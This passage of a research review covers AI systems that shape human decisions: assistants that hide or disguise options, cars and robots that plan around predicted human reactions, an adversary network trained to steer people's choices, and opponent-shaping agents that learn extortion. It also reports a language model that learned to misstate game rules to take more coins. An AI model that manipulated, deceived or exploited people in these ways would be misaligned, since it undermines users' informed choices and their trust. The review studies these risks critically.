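|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If the two could pool their knowledge, the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed. Being able to share only part of it can make the AI defer less often.

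### Drawing out a preference

The second incentive arises when the person has information that the AI needs. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer specializes in graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU is made by Intel or AMD. The AI knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for them.

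If both available computers are CPU machines, the person picks their favourite brand and the AI learns nothing about the preference that matters more. The AI can instead make one look like a GPU machine and see which the person picks. The right choice now is worth 1 and the right choice later is worth 10. If all preferences are equally likely and independent, the average payoffs are as follows:

| What the AI does | Choice now | Choice later | Total |
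|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real machines and asks | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

Disguising a machine loses the person half a point now, because they can no longer tell the brands apart, but gains them five points later. It is also more troubling interference than the filtered list, because the display includes a machine that does not exist, while everything on the list was true.

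The incentive depends on the person choosing whatever gives the most immediate reward. Someone playing optimally could use the choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". That would also yield 10.5 without interference, but only if the AI knew the code. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible.

A channel from the AI to the person does not solve the problem, because the person has the information that the AI lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that when there are channels in both directions, at least one optimal pair of policies involves neither kind of interference, even if the person takes observations at face value and chooses actions by their immediate reward.

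They argue against having the AI just ask, because it may have many decisions to make and asking about each would be cumbersome. This seems a weak defence of the disguise in their own example. Asking is better there unless the inconvenience to the person exceeds 0.5, half the value of getting the right brand once, and a single answer would settle every later choice between GPU and CPU machines. The argument is stronger when an assistant must learn hundreds of small preferences.

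### Making the choice easier

The third incentive comes from human error, and it can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can give them a full manual, which shows which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which shows only which is better. For someone who sees only the summary, the better setting is therefore worth 4 on average.

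A perfectly rational person would choose correctly with either document. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β = 1, the results are:

| What the person learns | Chance of choosing the worse setting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Manual, average of both cases | 13.5% | 3.86 |
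| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The AI therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. The summary helps because it hides that the choice sometimes hardly matters, so the person takes the same care every time. Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't depend on the document's length.

The strength of this incentive depends on β. In this example, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77, and the summary is better above that. The summary's advantage is never more than about 0.09, or roughly 2%. Showing the summary to someone whose β is really 0.25 leaves them about 0.34 worse off, about four times the maximum gain. Withholding the manual is therefore worthwhile in expectation only if the AI has a fairly accurate model of the person's errors.

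For any β, however, there is some game in which the AI's best policy interferes by both definitions. Better communication would not remove this incentive, because the extra information causes the mistakes.

Economists have found a similar effect with a different model of human limitations. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models people who ignore some of what they could learn because attention takes effort. An adviser who wants them to decide well may then leave out some facts so that they attend to others. Providing everything is guaranteed to be best only if the decision involves a single issue. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) reaches the same conclusion in a simpler model and shows which information people will willingly absorb in full.

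The adviser in *Attention Management* judges a reader's decision without counting the effort of paying attention. A reader who can choose what to read loses options when the adviser removes material. Their decision may improve, which the adviser would count as help, but they cannot end up better off by their own measure, which includes effort.

An adviser who will help the same person repeatedly has more reason to be informative. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), an algorithm chooses which facts a person may consider. Showing familiar facts leads to better decisions immediately, while showing more informative ones teaches the person how much those facts matter. The more weight the algorithm gives to the future, the more often it picks the informative facts.

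### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated 30,000 trials of a game in which hiding something both communicates and destroys information. A person chooses one of five products. Each is worth H + R, where H and R are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees only H, and the AI sees R for some of the products. The AI can hide products but cannot say anything about them. The person then chooses among the visible products, favouring those with higher H to a degree set by β.

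The trade-off is easiest to see for a person who always picks the visible product with the highest H. The average values can then be worked out exactly.

| Products hidden | AI sees no R values | AI sees all five R values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An AI that knows nothing about R only does harm by hiding products. One that sees every R does best to hide the two or three products with the worst R values. If it hides four, it has in effect made the choice itself, and the person's knowledge of H is wasted. If the AI could tell the person the R values, the average would rise to 1.48, which is higher than even the best amount of hiding achieves.

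In the simulations too, the AI did better by hiding more products when it had more private information. The simulations also varied β while the AI knew two R values. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the decision for them, even though it knew less than they did. When the person chose more reliably, the AI did best by leaving them more options. No real people took part, and the simulated person never considered why a product was missing.

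### Why they call it interference

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference can make people less certain without giving them false beliefs. Someone's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A person can stay calibrated despite interference if they know the rules of the game and the AI's policy. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, they need to know its initial policy and how it updates. If they don't know the policy, they can instead start with calibrated probabilities for the policies the AI might have.

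Suppose the AI in the installation example deletes every error message. Someone who knows this learns nothing from seeing no errors, so they still give the installation a 50% chance of having worked and skip the experiment. Someone who believes they would see any errors takes their absence as proof of success, runs the experiment and loses 0.5 on average. The AI does the same thing in both cases, but only the second person has a false belief.

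Even the disguised computer passes this test. If the AI always disguises one CPU machine as a GPU machine when no real one is on offer, and this happens half the time, a person who knows this will give any apparent GPU machine a 50% chance of being real. Most people would still call the display deceptive if nobody had told them about the policy.

No user of a language-model assistant knows its policy in the required sense, and this can lead to worse decisions. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare people who understand how an algorithm selects the facts it shows them with people who take the selection for granted. A selection rule that is optimal for the first group can do arbitrarily badly for the second.

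Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose their interference and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the AI could tell the user that it has hidden the incompatible versions and provide a button to show them. The user would then benefit from the filter and still be able to see everything it removed.

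## Cars, robots and choice experiments that use predicted human reactions

Emmons and colleagues tested their ideas about interference only on simulated people. Other researchers have built human models and used them to change what real people do in a driving simulator, with a robot arm, in drone racing and in laboratory choice tasks.

### A car that plans through the driver's response

A self-driving car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles will keep out of their way and may wait a long time to change lanes. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) points out that the car's movements affect what nearby drivers do, and that the car can plan to use those effects.

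The car first needs a reward function for the driver. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) describes how the team obtained one from a single person, who drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on a few features that best explained this person's driving. The features covered staying on the road, keeping to the middle of the lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions.

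Planning then takes two nested steps. Let x be the present state of the road, u_R the car's controls over the next short period, and u_H the driver's controls over the same period. The inner step predicts the driver's best response to each plan the car might follow:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The outer step picks the plan that is best for the car, given that response:

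u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The car carries out the first step of this plan and then plans again. In a full game, the driver would also try to influence the car, but Sadigh argues that such a game is too hard to compute and that people don't solve games in everyday tasks. Sadigh therefore assumes that the driver correctly anticipates the car's next few moves and only responds to them.

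A small example shows the effect of nesting the steps. A car directly ahead of a driver chooses its speed w, and the driver responds with a speed v. The driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the car ahead, so R_H = −(v − 30)² − (v − w)², and the driver's best speed is halfway between 30 and w. The car's designers reward it for travelling at 30 and for slowing the driver towards 20, so R_R = −(w − 30)² − (v − 20)². If the car treats the driver's speed as fixed, it drives at 30 and so does the driver. If it accounts for how the driver will respond, it slows to 26, the driver slows to 28, and the car's reward rises from −100 to −80.

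To find good plans quickly, the program works out how its reward would change if it altered its controls slightly:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's own movement, and the second is the indirect effect through the driver's response. In the example, ∂u_H*/∂u_R is one half, because the driver slows by half as much as the car does. A car that left out the second term could still predict the driver well enough to avoid a collision, but it would not plan to change what the driver does.

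Ten licensed drivers tried the system with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary driving. In the other, the researchers added a term for something they wanted the driver to do.

| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly |
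| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the intended side |
| Driver crosses first | Backed up slightly at the intersection | Crossed first more often |

All of these differences were significant (p < 0.001), although the drivers who were meant to slow down did not match the model's predictions exactly. The researchers specified the effects they wanted but did not program the manoeuvres. A car can also influence people without being given that goal. For example, a car whose only objective is to reach its destination quickly may merge in front of someone because it predicts that they will brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that a car that planned this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

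The driver's reward function appears only in the inner step. The car predicts that the driver will brake because the driver dislikes collisions, but the outer step doesn't account for the time the driver loses. In an assistance game, the human's reward function, R_H, would appear in both steps.

The researchers wanted to benefit the public. Sadigh's overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the aim as influencing people towards safer outcomes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the same nested optimization to fit more traffic onto a road. It says, without suggesting wrongdoing, that optimizing the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver's actions. A driver whom the car slows down could benefit from smoother traffic, but the car does not check whether that driver does.

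### Provoking a reaction in order to learn from it

One driver's reward function will not fit everybody. An aggressive driver may not brake for a merging car, and a distracted one may not see it. Sadigh therefore had the car keep a probability b(θ) for each type of driver, update it by Bayes' rule after each reaction, and add a reward for becoming less uncertain:

λ · [H(b) − H(b′)] + R_R

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, b′ is the updated belief, and λ sets how much the information is worth.

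Suppose a car's model gives equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver continue as before, so it gains no information. Suppose that if it edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. Braking then raises the probability of "attentive" to 82%, and not braking lowers it to 11%. On average the manoeuvre removes about 0.4 bits of uncertainty, so the car will make it if λ is large enough for that gain to outweigh the risk and delay.

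Edging into the next lane, braking in front of the driver and inching into an intersection all emerged from the planning. Eight people drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone. The car that provoked reactions identified whether they were paying attention more accurately than one that only observed them. It interfered with people to learn about them, as did the AI that disguised a computer to find out what its user preferred.

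This can be dangerous if the rest of the objective is poorly specified. Sadigh reports that the ordinary reward function, which was meant to balance safety against progress, was inadequate. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the person's vehicle or collided with it.

### A robot that plans over how a person learns

Sadigh's car changes what a driver does over the next few seconds. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built a robot that also predicts how a person's beliefs, preferences or goals will change with experience. They write the person's current state of mind as θ_H and describe learning as a rule f:

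next θ_H = f(initial θ_H, everything the person has seen and done so far)

Nobody can observe θ_H directly, so Tian and colleagues assume that people act roughly optimally given what they currently believe and want. They then train a neural network to find the f that makes people's recorded actions most probable. The robot treats θ_H as part of the state of the world. Its movements affect what the person sees, and therefore the next θ_H, so the robot can plan movements to change θ_H.

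In one simulation, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays. Only one tray has enough room, and only the robot has detected this. The arm's movement is an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. The robot's reward favours reaching the right tray and penalises effort and departures from the person's command, but it contains no term for what the person wants.

The "static" assistant treats the person's goal as fixed, while the "learning" assistant uses the fitted rule f. Suppose the task takes ten steps. The assistant can correct the person gently throughout, with a penalty of 1 per step, or push hard for two steps, with a penalty of 3 each. If the hard push persuades the person to aim for the right tray, no more corrections are needed and the total penalty is 6 rather than 10. The static assistant predicts that it will still need eight gentle corrections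 after the push, for a total of 14, so it never chooses the push.

In simulation, the learning assistant exerted more effort early on, which shifted the person's goal. The robot then needed to help less and got the object into the right tray with a lower total penalty. The static assistant did not push hard enough to change the person's mind, and after repeated penalties for the disagreement, it switched to carrying out the person's commands. The planner was not told to persuade anyone, but it found that changing the person's goal reduced the total penalty.

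However, persuasion was possible because the researchers assumed that both kinds of simulated person would revise their goal towards whatever explained the arm's actual movement. Someone who saw the arm drift towards the left-hand tray would start to want that tray. A real person might instead conclude that the arm was faulty. Tian and colleagues also note that one could describe the person as having a fixed aim, such as putting the object away, and changing only a subgoal. On that description, the robot is correcting a mistake about how to achieve that aim.

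The simulation also assumes that the robot has better information than the person. If its sensors had confused the trays, the same planning would have steered the person towards a full one. It would also have removed a useful warning, because a person who has adopted the robot's goal stops giving commands that conflict with it.

Tian and colleagues' user study was about teaching, and they did not test this kind of goal change on real people. Participants used hand gestures to guide a robot arm around a diamond-shaped path while software made the arm drift in one direction. The researchers fitted the learning model to data from 12 people and ran the test with another 10. The teaching robot's reward penalized both errors in the person's understanding of the arm and interference with the person's commands.

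The robot began by exaggerating the drift so people would notice it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot than when they practised without it (p = 0.001). Yet they did not report performing better or understanding the arm better, perhaps because they spent so little time with each version. The robot was still modifying their commands during these measurements, so the study does not show how well people would have done once it stopped.

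Tian and colleagues warn about errors in the fitted rule. If people have a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the neural network will adjust its other estimates to compensate, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

### Coaching for when the AI is gone

An assistant that keeps correcting someone's mistakes can leave them dependent on it. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore reward an AI coach for how well the learner would perform without it, which they call the value of independence. The learner in their model wants to do well now, with whatever help is available. Because the coach and the learner have different rewards, the situation is not an assistance game.

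That difference partly reflects how they describe the learner. Someone who signs up for coaching presumably wants to improve, and including that wish in the reward function could make the difference much smaller.

Their coach teaches people to fly a racing drone through gates in a simulator. It blends the learner's commands with those of an expert AI pilot:

executed action = λ · (expert's action) + (1 − λ) · (learner's action)

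Here λ runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control), with separate values for the two steering controls. The coach sets λ from moment to moment based on the drone's situation and the learner's estimated skill.

Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners. These are Boltzmann-rational, with a β that rises with skill, and they can improve after either a success or a failure. If p is the chance of success, the chance of moving up a level is

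p · α_S + (1 − p) · α_F

where α_S and α_F are the chances of improving after a success and after a failure. The model assumes that beginners gain most from success and that skilled learners gain more from their mistakes.

Suppose heavy help gives a 90% chance of success and light help gives 50%. A beginner with α_S = 0.3 and α_F = 0.05 has a 27.5% chance of improving with heavy help and 17.5% with light help. A more skilled learner with α_S = 0.1 and α_F = 0.3 has a 12% chance with heavy help and 20% with light help, so light help is better for this learner, even though it leads to more failures. Calculating the value of independence directly takes a lot of computation, so the coach's training reward is the change in the simulated learner's skill. Wang and colleagues prove that if one coach makes improvement more likely than another does at every skill level, it also does at least as well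 on the original objective, provided that skill never falls and that more skilled learners do at least as well alone as less skilled ones.

In the user study, 33 people, mostly beginners, trained for about 40 minutes with one of three systems. One comparison system reduced its help by a fixed rule, and the other intervened as little as possible while keeping the flight safe and successful. All three also gave spoken advice and visual cues. Everyone flew two unassisted laps before the training and two after it.

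| System | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| AI coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help reduced by a fixed rule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values in the table compare each group with its own earlier performance. When Wang and colleagues compared the coach's group directly with the others, the differences were not statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), and each group had only 11 people. The study is good evidence that people improved with the coach, but weaker evidence that the coach taught them better than the alternatives.

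### Training a system to push people towards a target

The coach was trained on simulated learners before it was used with real ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used a similar procedure for a very different purpose. They first fitted a neural network to people's choices in a task. They then used this network in place of a person to train a second system, the "adversary", to elicit whatever pattern of behaviour they had specified. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

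Dezfouli and colleagues report that the adversary succeeded in all three kinds of task they tried. In the bandit task, people choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards. Another task tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action when a signal calls for it. The third involved social decisions.

As with the badge on option B, the adversary needed only predictions of what people would do next, not an estimate of what they valued. Interpreting the network can also show which of people's choice habits can be exploited, and this might help people detect and avoid bad decisions.

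The experiments show that people's learning and choices can be vulnerable to a system trained this way, but not how well it would work outside the laboratory, where people can usually consult others, look for information elsewhere or walk away. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli and Nock worked, responded to the study by urging organizations to learn what such technologies can and cannot do and to consider their risks and rewards.

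### What differs between the cases

Each of these systems relies on a prediction of how people react to what it does, but the predictions serve different objectives.

| System | What the human model predicts | What the system's reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A driver's best response to its plan | Its own driving, plus any chosen effect on the driver |
| Robot arm with trays | How the person's goal will change | Reaching the right tray with little interference |
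| Teaching robot arm | How the person's understanding will change | Accurate understanding with little interference |
| Drone coach | How success and failure will change skill | Greater skill |
| Adversary | The person's next choice | The target behaviour |

Changing the objective could turn a helpful system into a harmful one without any change to the human model. The drone coach's training reward is the learner's new skill level minus the old one. Reversing the sign would train it to hold learners back, with the same simulated learners and account of how people improve. A designer could also make Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary helpful by giving it a target that benefits the person, such as reducing their mistakes.

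People might not agree to a robot's method even if its objective is good. The teaching robot's objective is for people to understand the arm correctly, but it starts by making the arm seem more biased than it is. Someone told about this beforehand might accept it as a useful exercise, though they might also discount what they saw and learn more slowly.

The other methods depend on secrecy to different degrees. Drone pilots can know exactly what their coach is rewarded for and still benefit from the coaching. A driver who knows why a car has merged ahead must still brake to avoid hitting it. The car's tests of attention are easier to defeat. When a driver seemed distracted at the intersection, the car stopped and even backed up to make room, so a driver who knew this could pretend to be distracted to go first. People in the bandit task would also have a reason to change their behaviour if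 they knew a program was trying to steer them. They could stop treating the rewards as a guide to which option was better.

All the participants had volunteered for an experiment, but in ordinary use some people would have much less choice than others. A student pilot can choose a coach, ask for less help or stop the lessons, while drivers on a public road cannot choose which cars they share it with or tell a car not to make plans that rely on their willingness to brake.

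## Learning agents that shape each other, for cooperation or exploitation

In the experiments with cars, robots and choice tasks, only the machine planned around how the other party would react. Cooperative AI also covers groups of agents that have their own goals and learn from one another, so each agent may be able to model the others.

### Skills that serve cooperation and coercion

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that the skills agents need for cooperation also help them coerce others through threats or force. Understanding another agent makes it easier to find a deal that suits both sides, but also reveals the other's weaknesses. An agent that has learned to send messages others believe can use the same skill to deceive them. Binding commitments make both promises and threats more credible. The two sets of skills are hard to separate, partly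 because cooperation often depends on punishing those who break agreements.

They still propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and they expect this benefit to outweigh the harm to outsiders in many cases. If everyone gets better at coercion, the gains should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also note that large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in biological and cultural evolution.

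Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for advances that favour cooperation over coercion, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent observed. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise recommends making faster progress on skills that reliably improve welfare than on dangerously dual-use ones.

The cancelling argument works only if both sides improve, so it doesn't apply to someone facing a much more skilled agent. Dafoe and colleagues also accept that it is weaker when coercion destroys value rather than transferring it. Research on opponent shaping (influencing how another agent learns) provides some quantitative evidence on both points.

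### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these rewards, cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting is therefore best in a single round, although two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Over many rounds, a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other does. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

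Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that raises its reward fastest:

Δθ₁ = δ · ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, in which an agent instead maximizes the reward it will get after the other agent's next learning step:

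V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

For a small step, this is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating through Δθ₂ gives the LOLA update:

Δθ₁ = δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

LOLA's added term combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy (∇₂V₁) with how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns (∇₁∇₂V₂). Sadigh's car used a similar indirect term, but for the car's effect on a driver's next movement rather than on what the driver learns.

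A simplified version of the game shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 defects and a + r after agent 2 cooperates, so that r measures how strongly it reciprocates. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q whatever happened before. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards per round are:

V₁ = −2 + 2q − (a + rq)

V₂ = −2 + 2(a + rq) − q

If q is fixed, raising a or r lowers agent 1's reward, so an ordinary learner lowers both until it always defects. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to the gradient for r, because stronger reciprocity gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate. When q and r are both 0.5, the gradient for r is −0.5 + 3η, which is positive if η is above 1/6. LOLA adds nothing to the gradient for a, because unconditional cooperation doesn't affect what agent 2 gains by cooperating. Agent 1 therefore stops rewarding defection and, if η is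 large enough, rewards cooperation more.

Each policy in the experiments had five parameters, which set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Across 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged close to −1 per round, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected and averaged close to −2.

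These agents had exact access to each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where each player has a colour. Taking any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour, as an AI would have to do with a person.

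### From reciprocity to extortion

In the simplified game, agent 1 can get cooperation without fully reciprocating. When a is 0, cooperating gains agent 2 a net 2r − 1 per round, so an ordinary learner will move towards full cooperation if r is above one half. If r is 1, both agents end up with −1. If r is 0.6, agent 2 still learns to cooperate every time, but agent 1 gets −0.6 and agent 2 gets −1.8. Agent 2 does slightly better than under mutual defection (−2), and agent 1 keeps most of the benefit. Game theorists call such strategies extortion.

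LOLA accounts for only one small learning step by the other agent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called M-FOS that accounts for many. It treats a series of games as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game. Between games, the other agent learns in its usual way. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most reward over 100 games, without knowing the other agent's learning rule. The table combines results from Foerster and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, who used the same rewards.

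| Pairing | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| M-FOS and ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

The ordinary learner scores lower than LOLA but higher than it would against another ordinary learner, so being shaped by a more sophisticated agent is not always bad for it. But against M-FOS, it scores lower than if both had always defected. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the ordinary learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection. The ordinary learner changes its policy too gradually to keep up.

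Foerster and colleagues had found no benefit in trying to exploit LOLA by anticipating its update, but Lu and colleagues' M-FOS did exploit LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, as shown in the table. A version trained with PPO settled into near-cooperation with LOLA, with scores of about −1.03 and −1.02.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) found that every shaping method they tested in the prisoner's dilemma reached extortion-like policies against an ordinary learner.

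### When both sides can shape

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the same method can lead to extortion in one pairing and cooperation in another. An extortionate policy rewards the other agent for cooperating more, so when two agents use such policies against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

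This also explains LOLA's behaviour. LOLA predicts how the other agent will learn, starting from that agent's current policy, so when it anticipates only a few steps, it is in effect still playing against another LOLA agent. When Meulemans and colleagues had it anticipate many steps, the predicted agent became more like an ordinary learner. Two such LOLA agents were then less likely to cooperate. They tried to extort each other, and both got low rewards.

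Whether agents that can shape others learn to cooperate also depends on who else is in the group. They learned to cooperate when trained with a mixture of ordinary learners and other shapers, but stayed in mutual defection when trained only with other shapers. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that shapers need to see others learn before they can discover that their own actions influence that learning.

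These results partly support Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis, since two capable shapers often do much better than two ordinary learners, but the game of chicken is a counterexample. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither does, both lose 100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA usually went straight to make the other player swerve. It scored 0.94 against an ordinary learner but −85.96 against another LOLA agent, so the two agents' coercive abilities did not cancel out.

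The newest of these methods is DUOS, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They train a neural network to act as the learning rule instead of designing one by hand. Once trained, the network uses only its own rewards and the moves it observes, and has no access to the other agent's policy, learning rule or rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The ordinary learner had therefore come to cooperate because of how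 DUOS changed its behaviour over time. But in the Coin Game, DUOS behaved much like an ordinary learner and did not shape its opponent.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first study of shaping between language models. Both players were copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, and they played five games of 20 rounds. One player, the ordinary learner, updated after each game. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. This let the shaper learn how its moves affected the other model's training.

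The researchers then changed the shaper's rewards. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they raised its reward for mutual cooperation enough to make cooperating together its best outcome, and left the other model's rewards unchanged. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
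|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The second row is the clearest evidence in this work that the same ability can help or harm. The shaping method and the ordinary learner's rewards were the same as in the first row, but changing the shaper's objective raised the ordinary learner's score from 0.10 to 2.86. Adding the two players' rewards together worked less well, because Garcia Segura and colleagues report that it shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperated and the other model defected. The models could only choose between fixed moves and could not talk, so the study does not show how language would affect shaping.

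In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which two players talk and then divide ten coins in each round. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins to take. Players average 50 each per round if they are honest and always give the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both always demand everything.

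Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model maximized its own reward, produced greedy players. Piche and colleagues also trained a model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with fixed weights. The trained model learned to misstate the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and to demand more coins on that basis. GPT-OSS-120B often went along with this, but it was running at low reasoning effort, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

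As an alternative, they adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Where ordinary training weights agent 1's action at time t by its own advantage, A₁(t), Advantage Alignment uses:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing recently. Training also favours actions that benefit agent 2 if the sum is positive, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it is negative. This is a form of reciprocity. The constant β sets its strength, and γ is the discount factor.

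| What the model learned from | With a copy of itself | With a greedy player | With an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 (partner gets 17.5) |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 (partner gets 50.6) | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (partner gets 30.0) | 44.9 (partner gets 37.1) |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for protection against greedy players. A new model trained to maximize its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate with it. However, two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play. Advantage Alignment players also exploited, to some extent, players that always cooperate.

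### What carries over to people

A person using an AI system is usually in the ordinary learner's position. People notice what works and adjust, but they seldom know how the system learns or how their reactions will change it. A company can train its system on many interactions, while each user sees only their own. The case where two shapers push each other towards cooperation is therefore probably less relevant to people than the case where one shaper faces an ordinary learner.

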